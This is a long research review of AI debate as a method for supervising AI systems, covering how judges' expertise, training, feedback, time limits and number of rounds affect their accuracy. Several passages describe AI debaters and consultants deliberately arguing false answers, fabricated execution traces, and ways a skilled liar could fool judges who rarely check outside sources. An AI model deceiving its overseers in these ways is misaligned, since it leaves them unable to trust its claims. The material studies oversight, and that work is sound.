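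Claude 3 Opus refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the team removed those hints. On easy questions, it still sometimes refused, or switched sides and argued for the truth. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the honest debaters also made more mistakes. The team also gave each model a step-by-step record of the program running, which another copy of Claude had altered where necessary to support the false answer. The records helped only slightly, if at all. One consultant stated that 14 is less than 5, an error a judge could spot without knowing how to program.

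The judges also had weaknesses. They rarely searched for outside information, and some of their searches were for a single variable name, which is just a label the programmer made up. They relied instead on contradictions between a debater's statements. One judge trusted a consultant, without much confidence, because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. The team thought dishonest debaters were perhaps a bit less consistent, but honest ones contradicted themselves too. The lack of searching worried the team because a better liar could invent false but consistent rules of Python, which only an outside source would expose. A reader of the postmortem suggested that judges ask both debaters what to look up.

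The team abandoned the project in that form and did not count the result against debate, since the test had not included a persuasive liar. They wanted models that had not been trained against deception, or models deliberately trained to mislead.

Later models have removed part of this obstacle. Carro and colleagues required each Claude Opus 4.5 debater to keep to reasoning that fit its assigned side, because a model trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward agreeing with its opponent. Their consultants persuaded non-experts of false scientific statements roughly as easily as true ones. The code questions would still need replacing. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a study with AI judges, dropped APPS because its answers were low quality, and the study's models had already reached the ceiling on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval.

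### Expertise that judges report themselves

Asking people about their experience is much cheaper than recruiting professionals. Liu and colleagues asked the judges of their detective debates about four kinds of experience and found that none predicted better verdicts. The four were judging debates, taking part in them, reading detective stories or solving mystery puzzles, and familiarity with the rhetorical trick in the debate they read.

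The clearest difference was that judges who said they were very familiar with detective stories and puzzles did worse than those with little familiarity. They were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% (p = 0.048). Perhaps fans expect the twists of published mysteries and distrust the obvious suspect. But the researchers compared four measures with two outcomes, accuracy and siding with the slanted debater. In eight independent tests, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about a third of the time.

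Judges who knew a trick by name showed no sign of being better protected against it. The estimated odds of siding with the slanted debater did not change with each extra point of familiarity on a seven-point scale (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.14). Across the full scale, however, that interval allows for anything from the odds falling by more than half to the odds more than doubling. Judges with moderate judging experience sided with the slanted debater somewhat more often than novices or veterans, though this pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

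Self-reports like these are an imperfect measure of expertise. One person's "very familiar" may be another's "somewhat", and nobody tested whether the judges knew what they said they knew. Judges answered the questions about bias after giving their verdicts, when the debate may have changed how expert they felt. Even a perfect measure of expertise might have shown no relationship with accuracy, because each judge gave only one verdict and overall accuracy was close to guessing.

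People can also overrate how well they are doing on a task while they are doing it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily saw that the code was faulty when a failed check exposed the problem, but they often missed it, while feeling highly confident, when nothing flagged it. Briefly testing whether candidates can find errors would be safer than asking them how good they are at it.

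### Experts and laypeople on the same material

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had subject experts and laypeople judge the same AI debates on questions with known answers. Researchers have asked professionals to assess AI arguments, but usually without a lay group and often on questions without a correct answer.

For *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), experienced criminal investigators scored AI-written defense arguments for 50 cases without knowing which of two systems had written each one. They gave the arguments from a general-purpose debate system an average of 2.87 out of 5. These scores measure the quality of the arguments, so an investigator could give a high score to a defense of a guilty person.

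For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of AI arguments for the same side of a case and picked the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with the roughly 90 expected by chance. Their shared legal training evidently gave them no common standard of persuasiveness, so screening expert judges by inter-annotator agreement would have been nearly useless on this task.

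The closest to a direct comparison comes from medicine. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy, completeness and conveying urgency. Laypeople rated all three favorably, with little difference between them. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers more accurate and complete. They tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate.

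These results suggest that laypeople miss differences in quality that doctors can see. However, there were only 15 raters, and the laypeople were about 25 years old on average. They also read one answer at a time. In a debate, an opponent might have closed much of the gap by pointing out a missing warning.

*Confirmation bias* did not include an expert group. In its first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, which was right on three of the four. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Overall accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% that participants would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Showing both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but it helped when the model was wrong.

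Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Only one of them reported already knowing the answer. In 40 of these cases, they drew contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together from its replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer when they questioned it. Non-experts can therefore catch some errors just by questioning the model, although they missed most of them. A comparison group of lawyers and doctors answering the same questions would have shown how many more errors experts catch.

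Professional judges might not score higher than students. *Judge AI* (2026) repeats, with a language model, experiments in which Spamann and Klöhn had real judges and students decide the same cases. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges and closely matched the students. Legal scholars have long disputed whether this makes the professionals worse, because part of a judge's skill may be knowing when a rule gives a bad result. An experimenter who used the rule as the ground truth would count that skill as error.

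A fair comparison would record each person's credence before and after the debate. Experts who rise from 80% to 85% accuracy finish ahead of laypeople who rise from 50% to 75%, but the debate helped the laypeople much more. Researchers could also compare the two groups on only the questions where both began unsure, which would separate skill at weighing arguments from prior knowledge.

### Whether to hire experts

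The best reason to hire experts is that they can check claims. The physicians' ratings support this, as does a study of teaching. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and showed the assessments to experts. Given one planted error and one correct assessment, the experts agreed less with the error 77% of the time (chance is 50%). That is useful but far from perfect, and laypeople did not take the same test.

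Experts are plausibly also harder to impress with technical language, but this is untested. Liu and colleagues estimated that jargon moved verdicts by 7.2 percentage points toward the side that used it, with a confidence interval from −3.9 to 17.8. Only 6 of the 75 people who read a jargon-filled debate correctly named the trick. None of the analyses compared people who understood the terms with people who didn't. A forensic scientist would probably recognize empty forensic jargon, but may be as easily impressed as anyone else by financial jargon.

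Irving and Askell cite evidence that knowledge of a field reduces bias, but an expert judge who has published an opinion also has a reason to defend it. *EduPanel* gives some idea of how firmly experts hold to their own assessments. After seeing the AI system's output, they revised 17% of their ratings when the output was correct and 21% when it contained a planted error. It is troubling that good advice changed their ratings no more often than bad advice did. The low revision rate after bad advice is not itself a failing, because experts should keep their ratings in that case.

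Experts may also stop judging the debate and solve the problem themselves. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), domain experts were asked to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests by hand and comparing their marks with the AI's. This is a sound way to check a few tests, but it requires the labor that the AI was supposed to save, and it fails on questions that the expert can't answer.

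Expert judges can also make an experiment much more expensive. At the $5.40 per verdict that Khan and colleagues paid, 260 verdicts from non-experts cost about $1,400. If experts charged five times as much, and the experiment needed 750 verdicts because the experts already knew many of the answers, the bill would be about $20,000 for each format.

Organizers can't always solve the shortage with money, because some questions span several fields. Irving and Askell give the example of deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing such work among specialists. Each specialist supplies only a "complementary label", which rules out a wrong answer without identifying the right one, and a statistical method combines these labels to estimate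 an AI system's accuracy. A debate judge must judge the whole question, so organizers who borrowed the idea would need a panel in which each member rules on the claims in their own field.

Specialists from a neighboring field might be a good compromise, since they could check a method or a statistic without knowing the answer in advance. They already make similar judgments when they review research. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One accepted an AI model's criticism while admitting, "I am not an expert on the analysis of these data". That scientist may have recognized a sound argument despite lacking this expertise, or may have deferred to a confident one. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing similar reviewers on criticisms known to be valid or invalid,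 with an opponent arguing the other side.

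## Training judges and giving them feedback

Organizers who can't hire better judges can try to improve the ones they have. Debate researchers have let judges practice, shown them the correct answers, scored their credences and discussed their mistakes with them. Three studies describe these steps in detail:

| Study | Practice before the main experiment | Correct answers shown during it | Other help |
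|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Pilot sessions for some judges | After every session | Leaderboard, live score display, review meetings |
| Khan and colleagues | 24 easy questions with answers, then 24 hard ones without | Never | Calibration game |
| Liu and colleagues | One short debate with an explained answer | Never | None |

### Feedback at New York University

Michael and colleagues gave their judges the most feedback. After seeing the correct answer, all participants filled out a form about the session. Judges explained why they had been right or wrong and rated how sound their reasoning looked in hindsight. The debaters, who had read the story, also rated the judge's reasoning.

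The team also met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong. They discussed a story only after all participants had finished debating or judging it, to avoid giving away answers. By the time these meetings became regular, the participants had a lot of experience with human debates, so they mostly discussed consultancies and AI debaters.

Much of the resulting advice was about getting evidence out of a consultant who may be hiding it. Judges should press for many quotations and ask for the lines around a passage the consultant has quoted. They can also ask about a part of the story the consultant hasn't mentioned, even one picked at random. They should ask for evidence against the other answer, or describe how that answer could be true and see how the consultant tries to disprove it. Asking for evidence in favor of the other answer may not work, because a liar can reply that there is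 none. The participants also warned each other not to trust a consultant merely for being responsive.

One published transcript shows a judge using similar questions in a debate. The judge had to decide whether a Russian spy sold guns to some Cubans to make them scapegoats or to cause trouble for the Americans. At first the judge leaned 70% toward the trouble answer, believing that the debater for the scapegoat answer had never mentioned the guns. The judge asked that debater to explain a quotation and asked the opponent for one complete passage. After the replies, the judge admitted overlooking the guns and moved to 60% for the scapegoat answer. The judge then noticed that the evidence for this answer came from later in the story and that the opponent had not contested it, and finished at 99% for the scapegoat answer, which was correct. On the same question, a human consultant misled the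 judge.

Other tips exploited the weaknesses of GPT-4. Judges learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story, because a model arguing for the wrong answer might reveal the right one. They also learned that an argument with few quotations, or irrelevant ones, was a sign of dishonesty. One tip was to threaten to vote against the model unless it replied only with quotations. These tricks may have raised accuracy with GPT-4, but they would be less effective against a model that was better at lying.

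Dishonest consultants also learned from the meetings that they could deny that any contrary evidence existed, and that cooperating with a suspicious judge could help. They and the judges may therefore both have improved, with little change in the judges' accuracy.

### What an experiment can measure with and without feedback

Michael and colleagues wanted to know how well debate works once everyone has adapted to it, so that no participant can do better by changing only their own strategy (a Nash equilibrium). They could collect only a few hundred sessions, so they used feedback to help people adapt faster. Their 84% accuracy in human debates is an average over this learning period, for judges who kept finding out the correct answers. Supervisors won't get this feedback when they use debate on questions with unknown answers.

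Khan and colleagues designed their training around this problem. Their judges saw the answers only to easy questions, so the experiment measures how well people judge hard questions after learning from easy ones. This is closer to how supervisors would work.

Withholding feedback also makes it easier to compare debate with consultancy. If judges kept learning during the experiment, what they learned in one format could affect their results in the other. They might also start to predict whether the next consultant would lie. For example, a judge who knew that exactly half of the consultants were dishonest would have a reason, after several honest ones in a row, to distrust the next, whatever it argued. Khan and colleagues avoided this by randomizing each consultant's honesty separately instead of giving every judge equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants.

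Liu and colleagues gave much less training, because each participant judged only one debate. Participants first had to answer a question about the purpose of the task, in at most two attempts. They then read a four-turn practice debate, chose a side, and received the correct answer with an explanation of how to compare the two sides' evidence and reasoning. They had to spend at least 16 seconds on the practice debate. These steps make it less likely that participants reached wrong verdicts because they misunderstood the task, but the main results still come from people with almost no experience of judging debates.

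#### A score that confused judges

Feedback can also mislead judges. During the first two weeks, Khan and colleagues showed judges a total score meant to reward honest credences, but many judges concluded that the best strategy was to be as confident as possible on every question.

A judge who is right 90% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.180 if they always report 90%, and a slightly worse 0.185 if they always report 95%. Over 24 questions, luck moves the average score by about 0.11, so the judge can't tell from it that reporting 95% is a mistake.

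Khan and colleagues removed the score and told judges to aim for credences that matched how often they were right. They also had judges practice this with a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

The game may help explain why these judges were less overconfident than those at New York University, who always had a score on their screens. But the two groups also faced different debaters, and Khan and colleagues' interface capped credences at 95%. No comparison group skipped the game, so its effect is unknown.

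### Did training raise accuracy?

None of the debate studies randomly assigned human judges to training or no training, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Liu and colleagues gave everyone the same practice debate and did not record the answers as results. Khan and colleagues trained all 30 recruits. At New York University, every judge received feedback.

A learning curve, which plots accuracy against experience, would be weaker evidence, but Michael and colleagues don't report one. With their data, they could detect only a very large improvement. If they split the 154 human debates into an earlier and a later half, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 17 percentage points. Since overall accuracy was 84%, that would mean a rise from about 76% to 92%, which is almost their estimate of the highest possible score.

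Khan and colleagues have more data on judges' accuracy over time. Their judges gave 2,362 verdicts in seven smaller experiments in the weeks before the main one. Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92%, with no obvious sign of learning. But the researchers kept changing the questions, the instructions to the debaters, and the way they selected arguments, and some batches were so small that chance alone could move accuracy by three or four points. Judges also received no feedback during this period, so even constant accuracy would show only that practice without feedback did little.

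#### Trained AI judges

Khan and colleagues compared trained and untrained judges when the judges were AI models. They gave GPT-4-Turbo a few past debates labeled with the correct answers before asking it to judge a new one. With two to four examples, accuracy rose by about six percentage points. Adding more examples did not help further, and choosing debates that human judges had got wrong did not help either.

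They also trained a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on 569 examples from the New York University debates. It became more accurate when trained to predict the correct answer, but less accurate when trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Khan and colleagues suspect that copying human reasoning kept the model from learning to reason well itself. People learn differently from language models, so these results don't show that four worked examples would help a person. They do show that the comparison can be simple, since the researchers only had to test the same model with and without the training.

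### Why scores can rise without better judging

Even a clear upward trend in judges' accuracy may reflect better debaters rather than judges who have become better at weighing arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI debaters learned to win debates before an AI judge. The judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher with the fully trained debater than with an earlier version. The judge had never trained on either debater's transcripts, so the whole gain came from the debaters.

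Weaker debaters can lower judges' accuracy. In January 2024, after two months of regular work, Khan and colleagues' judges evaluated debates between older and less persuasive models. Their accuracy was lower than in any of the earlier experiments with GPT-4, though they had presumably not become worse at judging. At New York University, the same people served as judges and debaters, so a rise in accuracy over time could reflect better judging, better arguments by the honest side, or both.

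Judges can also become familiar with the source of the questions. Michael and colleagues asked judges to predict which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, and explained how the writers had created the questions. This was reasonable, since some questions were ambiguous or faulty. But judges who received feedback after every session could learn which kinds of wrong answer the writers tended to invent. This would raise their scores on QuALITY but would not help them judge a question about medicine.

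#### Learning one liar's habits

Judges may also learn to recognize how a particular debater lies. This may be why judges at New York University were right more often when GPT-4 was a dishonest consultant (87%) than when it was an honest one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can recognize a dishonest consultant from a badly told lie, but still have some doubt about an honest one.

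These figures imply that judges believed an honest AI consultant 74% of the time and a dishonest one 13% of the time. If half of the AI consultants were honest, judges sided with the consultant in about 44% of sessions. The same calculation gives about 64% for human consultants. Judges were therefore much more suspicious of GPT-4 than of humans, and this suspicion helped them because GPT-4 was bad at lying.

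The same suspicion would work less well against a better liar. Suppose judges still believed honest AI consultants 74% of the time, but caught dishonest ones only 60% of the time, as they did with human consultants. Their accuracy would fall from 80% to 67%. Organizers should report accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants, because the 80% alone would not reveal this risk.

Being suspicious of both sides is less useful in a debate, because one of them is always defending the correct answer. But a judge can still learn that the side with fewer quotations is usually lying. Experimenters could check for this by testing judges on debates where both sides quote equally often.

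### Training in nearby tasks

No one has run a trial of training for debate judges, so the best controlled evidence comes from other kinds of judgment. The closest is forecasting, where people also weigh incomplete evidence and state probabilities.

In the superforecasters' tournament, the randomly assigned course in probability taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for common biases. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the course improved both forecasters' calibration and their ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

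Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, studied forecaster training over four years of tournaments. The training took less than an hour, and trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's. People who practiced more also did better, but the organizers did not randomly assign the amount of practice, so more committed or capable forecasters may have practiced more.

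A gain of this size would mean a small increase in a debate judge's accuracy. A judge who is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% has a Brier score of 0.32. If that score improved by 6% to 11% and the judge remained perfectly calibrated, accuracy would rise to between 81.6% and 82.8%. The increase in accuracy could be smaller, because some of the forecasters' improvement came from better calibration, which can improve a judge's score without changing any verdicts.

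Even so, the training might be worth the cost. Khan and colleagues paid judges $35 an hour, so an hour of a judge's time costs about as much as six or seven verdicts. If the judge then gives 300 verdicts, a gain of two percentage points in accuracy would prevent about six mistakes.

#### Lie detection

Training has also helped people detect lies. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that had control groups. Trained people were more accurate by 0.33 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people.

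Training mainly improved people's ability to recognize lies (by 0.42 standard deviations) and barely changed how well they recognized true statements (0.06). If debate judges responded the same way, training would help them more with dishonest consultants than with honest ones.

Training people to examine what a speaker says had larger effects than training them to watch body language or listen to the voice. This is encouraging for debate, because judges usually have only the text. But telling people whether they had been right had only a small effect. If this is also true of debate judges, showing them the correct answer may help much less than explaining which claim should have changed their minds.

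#### Argument mapping

Longer training can have larger effects. In *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied a 12-week university seminar in which students used software to map arguments, connecting each reason and objection to the claim it supports or opposes. The students' scores on logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group's.

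The researchers did not randomly assign students to the seminar, so its students may have been more motivated. On an admission test, the reader can also take the stated facts as given and only has to work out what follows from them, but a debate judge has to consider what a dishonest debater has left out as well. Mapping could help by showing which claims the opponent never answered, but mapping takes time, and a 12-week course is practical only for judges who will stay for months.

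### Checklists and attention to evidence

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist, which is much cheaper than a course. Judges would use it to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues borrow the idea from proposals for courtroom judges and from competitive debating scoring sheets, and they say it still needs testing.

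Judges' mistakes in earlier experiments give a rough upper limit on how much a checklist could help. At New York University, judges were wrong in 16% of human debates, and in 38% of those cases they had missed a clear argument from the honest side. A checklist that prevented all of these oversights would raise accuracy by at most six percentage points. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the limit is three points. The real gain would be smaller, because many of the mistakes also had other causes.

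Khan and colleagues tested a related instruction on AI judges. Their software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, but under the first instructions, the AI judge ignored the marks. The researchers then wrote stricter instructions and changed the marks to test whether the judge used them. Accuracy fell when they marked the honest side's quotations as unverified, and rose when they did the same to the dishonest side's. Human judges may need this reminder less, since 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they already relied mostly on quotations.

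#### Physical evidence in the detective stories

One finding by Liu and colleagues seems to show what a checklist should contain. They asked judges to explain their verdicts and sorted 242 explanations by the main reason given. Judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. It is tempting to conclude that judges should look for physical evidence, but the results for the separate stories suggest otherwise:

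| Story | Right when citing physical evidence | Right when citing something else |
|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Diamond necklace | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| The other two stories | 2 of 3 (67%) | 51 of 129 (40%) |
| All four | 43 of 56 (77%) | 86 of 186 (46%) |

Almost all of the advantage comes from the diamond necklace story. The thief wore pointed heels that left dents in the bedroom carpet. The innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide the necklace. A judge who blamed the thief would naturally mention the dents, which count as physical evidence. Many of those who blamed the colonel mentioned his pockets, which the researchers classed as opportunity.

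We may therefore learn little more from the explanation than which suspect the judge chose. Judges also wrote their explanations after the verdict, so some may have picked a suspect for another reason and then looked for evidence to cite. Advising judges to focus on physical clues would do harm in a story where those clues pointed to the wrong person. Judges who cited physical evidence were also no better at resisting rhetoric. In the slanted debates, they sided with the slanted debater 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who gave an explanation.

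Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship doesn't prove that directing judges toward such evidence would help. A simple test would be to randomly split judges into two groups, show both the same debates, and ask only one group to check the evidence for each claim before deciding.

### A trial of judge training

A trial of training would need many more verdicts than an experimenter might expect. Suppose untrained judges are right 80% of the time and training raises this to 85%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the number of independent verdicts needed in each group is

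(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900.

Verdicts are independent only if each comes from a different judge. If one person gives 20 verdicts, they all partly reflect that person's skill, so they carry less information about the effect of training than verdicts from 20 people. To allow for this, the experimenter multiplies the total by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of verdicts per judge and ρ is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from lasting differences between judges. In Michael and colleagues' model, judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about five percentage points, which makes ρ about 0.05² / (0.85 × 0.15), or 0.02.

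| Verdicts per judge | Verdicts per group | Judges per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 10 | 1,060 | 107 |
| 20 | 1,240 | 63 |
| 50 | 1,790 | 36 |
| 100 | 2,690 | 27 |

Twenty verdicts per judge would be a reasonable compromise. Two groups of 63 judges would give about 2,500 verdicts, fewer than half as many as Khan and colleagues collected in total. At $5.40 per verdict, this would cost about $13,600 before training costs. But the estimate of ρ comes from only 19 people. If ρ is actually 0.05, each group needs 88 judges instead of 63. Each group would also need more judges if the training helped some people much more than others.

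The control group should judge the same 24 practice debates as the group that gets feedback, but without seeing the answers or an explanation of each mistake. Otherwise, the trial could not separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of practice. It makes sense to test the most promising combination of methods first, because each additional version of the training needs another full group of judges.

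For the final test, both groups should read the same static debates about new stories, without feedback. The experimenters should generate all the debates beforehand, so that the debaters can't improve during the trial. The analysis should include everyone assigned to training, even people who skipped part of it. Otherwise, a demanding course could seem to work because weaker judges dropped out.

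Finding enough questions is hard because no judge can see two about the same story, since the first debate would reveal part of the plot. After applying this rule and their other filters, Khan and colleagues had only 200 questions for their human judges. This is enough for each person to judge 24 practice debates and 20 test debates, but several people in each group would have to judge each question.

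A trial of this size could still miss a useful effect. If training debate judges works about as well as training forecasters, accuracy might rise from 80% to only 82.5%. Detecting that gain would take about 3,800 independent verdicts per group, or about 5,300 if each judge gives 20 verdicts, and the verdicts alone would cost about $57,000. Comparing credences as well as verdicts might reduce the number of verdicts needed, since training could improve a judge's calibration before it changes which answer they choose.

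## Limits on time, length and questions

How well trained judges perform also depends on how much time the organizers give them with the source text and the transcript, how many rounds the organizers set for the debate, and whether they let judges ask questions. It's easy to confuse these limits. For example, Michael and colleagues describe two earlier studies as giving judges 90 seconds with the story, but one of them allowed five minutes.

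| Study | Time with the story | Time with the transcript | Rounds | Questions from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, April 2022 | 90 seconds | The same 90 seconds | One | No |
| Parrish and colleagues, October 2022 | Five minutes per verdict | The same five minutes | Two | No |
| Michael and colleagues | None | No limit | The judge decides | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | None | Paid by the hour | Three | In interactive debates only |
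| Liu and colleagues | None | A minimum but no maximum | Three | No |

Debate did not help judges in the first two studies, but judges in the next two did well with it. The studies differ in almost every column, as well as in their judges and debaters, so the table alone can't show why the results differ.

### Ninety seconds with the story

For their first study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 writers to read stories from QuALITY and argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three snippets, short passages copied from the story. The writers worked separately, so neither side replied to the other.

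The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk. They could read the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer, which revealed the arguments, the snippets and the whole story, usually about 5,000 words long. When the time ran out, this material disappeared and they had 30 seconds to choose an answer. On other questions, the same workers saw the story and snippets without the arguments, or the story alone.

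The researchers give the accuracies separately for three groups of questions, according to why they had picked the wrong answer from QuALITY's options:

| Why the researchers picked the wrong answer | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had fooled hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers had called it the best distractor | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
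| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The snippets helped, but in all three groups judges did slightly worse with the arguments than with the snippets alone. The published set has 1,472 questions, and three workers judged each one in each condition. That makes about 4,400 verdicts per condition, so a real benefit of even three points would probably have shown up.

Most judges stopped before the 90 seconds were over. The median time was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with snippets, and 57 with snippets and arguments, so adding the arguments added only about three seconds. Two maximum-length arguments contain about 170 words, which would take 25 seconds to read even at 400 words per minute. Many judges probably skimmed the arguments, or read them instead of searching the story. In a survey of 91 workers, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them. Those who said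 they had read the arguments were no more accurate than the rest.

The pay gave workers a good reason to hurry. They earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer, so a worker who was right 71% of the time and took 57 seconds earned about 43 cents per question. Using the other 33 seconds would have cost the worker about 25 cents in earnings, as long as more questions were available. To make up for this, accuracy would have had to rise by more than 60 percentage points, which is impossible from 71%.

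This also makes it hard to learn much from the pilot, in which Parrish and colleagues gave 55 other workers 60, 90 or 120 seconds and found almost no difference in accuracy. These workers had the same pay scheme, so they may not have used the extra time. The longer limits also came in later rounds, when the workers had more practice. In the main experiment, accuracy rose by about four points between workers' first ten questions and their last ten.

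Michael and colleagues later suggested that judges paid little attention to the arguments because they could learn more by skimming the story. The results fit this explanation, because judges got about two-thirds of the questions right with the story alone. But judges can learn much more from arguments and quotations than from 90 seconds of skimming. Khan and colleagues' judges never saw the story and were right 88% of the time after a debate. However, they had three rounds to read and averaged about nine minutes per verdict across the whole project.

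### A second round and five minutes

A debater can mislead more freely when no one replies, so Parrish and colleagues added a second round. Writers wrote counterarguments to the arguments from the first study, and 16 judges gave two verdicts on each question, one before and one after reading the counterarguments. The judges had up to five minutes for each verdict and could look at the story both times.

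The five-minute limit came from a pilot with the same judges. They reached three-quarters of their verdicts on the first arguments within 101 seconds, and three-quarters of their verdicts with the story within 195 seconds. These times add up to just under five minutes.

As a comparison, the judges also gave two verdicts on questions for which they saw snippets but no arguments. These are the accuracies when they did not abstain:

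| Bonus scheme | Material besides the story | First verdict | Second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Snippets | 81% | 81% |
| Original | Snippets and arguments | 78% | 78% |
| Larger reward for abstaining | Snippets | 82% | 83% |
| Larger reward for abstaining | Snippets and arguments | 82% | 83% |

Neither the arguments nor the counterarguments had a statistically significant effect. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but there was no sign of one in the results. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the lack of effect. In a sample the researchers checked, about nine in ten counterarguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer, and the average quality rating was above 7 out of 10.

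The longer limit gave judges more time with both the arguments and the story. At 400 words per minute, a judge could read 2,000 words of the story in five minutes, compared with 600 in 90 seconds. If skimming the story made the arguments unnecessary in the first study, it may have done so more often in the second. To find out, the researchers would have had to give judges more time with only the arguments or only the story.

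### The price of another round

Michael and colleagues gave judges neither the story nor a time limit, and let them decide when to stop. Each further round took 0.05 points off the judge's logarithmic score. The researchers wanted to know what a judge with limited time and patience could achieve. In an unlimited debate, the debaters could eventually reveal the whole story, but this would take more than 50 rounds. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds.

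The debaters faced no such penalty. If they had, a debater who expected to lose would have had a reason to lose quickly, perhaps by arguing badly.

The researchers chose the size of the charge by considering a judge who is 90% sure. If *c* is the judge's credence in the answer they favor and *t* is the number of times they have continued, the score they expect is

*c* log₂ *c* + (1 − *c*) log₂(1 − *c*) − 0.05*t*.

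Before the penalty, the expected score is −0.469 at 90% and −0.402 at 92%. A rise from 90% to 92% therefore adds 0.067 points, which is more than the penalty, while a rise to 91% adds only 0.033 points, which is less.

This example leaves out the judge's uncertainty about the next round. A judge who knew that the round would take them to 92% should already be 92% sure. In practice, the round could raise or lower their credence, so they have to decide whether what they might learn is worth 0.05 points.

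Suppose a judge is 90% sure, and that if they are wrong, another round has some chance of exposing the mistake beyond doubt. If the round exposes no mistake, the judge becomes slightly more confident. By the same formula, the round is worth its scoring penalty if that chance is at least about 15%, or about 70% for a judge who is 99% sure. Overconfident judges will therefore stop too soon even if they follow the scoring rule perfectly. The most confident judges in the human debates were overconfident, so many of them had more to gain from another round than they realized.

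On average, a round of human debate added 0.09 points to the judge's score, which more than offset the penalty for each round. In human consultancies and in sessions with GPT-4, the average gain was 0.01 points or less, yet judges continued for about four rounds. These averages cover whole sessions, so they don't show how much a third or fourth round added.

### Stopping too soon

Judges had stopped after a single round in 25% of the human debates they got wrong. In another 8%, they had changed their minds and immediately ended the debate. For human consultancies, the figures were 8% and 4%.

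Stopping after one round is especially risky in a debate because the judge has read two opposing cases but no rebuttals. If a judge stops right after changing their mind, the debaters can't respond to the judge's new reasoning.

Michael and colleagues thought the charge for each round was low enough that judges would continue until they were very sure or another round seemed useless. They suggest that judges stopped early because another round also took time and effort, which the charge did not account for. Judges had to wait for both debaters to write, though pay was not the issue because they earned an hourly rate.

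The researchers propose making judges wait for at least one more round after the first round and after any change in their preferred answer. They also suggest a larger reward for being right. They did not test either idea, and no published experiment appears to have compared judges who must continue with judges who may stop.

The compulsory round could raise accuracy by about five percentage points at most. Judges gave about 24 wrong verdicts in 154 human debates, and about eight of these followed a single round or a last-minute change of mind. Correcting all eight would raise accuracy from 84% to 89%. The gain would be smaller if some of these judges repeated their mistake after another round, or if other judges abandoned a correct answer during it. To show that early stopping causes mistakes, researchers would need to know how often judges who stopped after one round were right.

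### Three rounds for everyone

Khan and colleagues avoided early stopping by fixing the length at three rounds. Debaters could state their case in the first round, criticize their opponent's in the second and defend their own in the third. All the human judges judged three-round debates, so the experiment doesn't show whether three rounds are better than two or four.

After the fourth of their smaller experiments, the researchers surveyed the 21 judges, and 16 replied. Seven of the 16 (44%) thought more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first round. This is a reason to test longer debates, but judges may enjoy having more to read without becoming more accurate.

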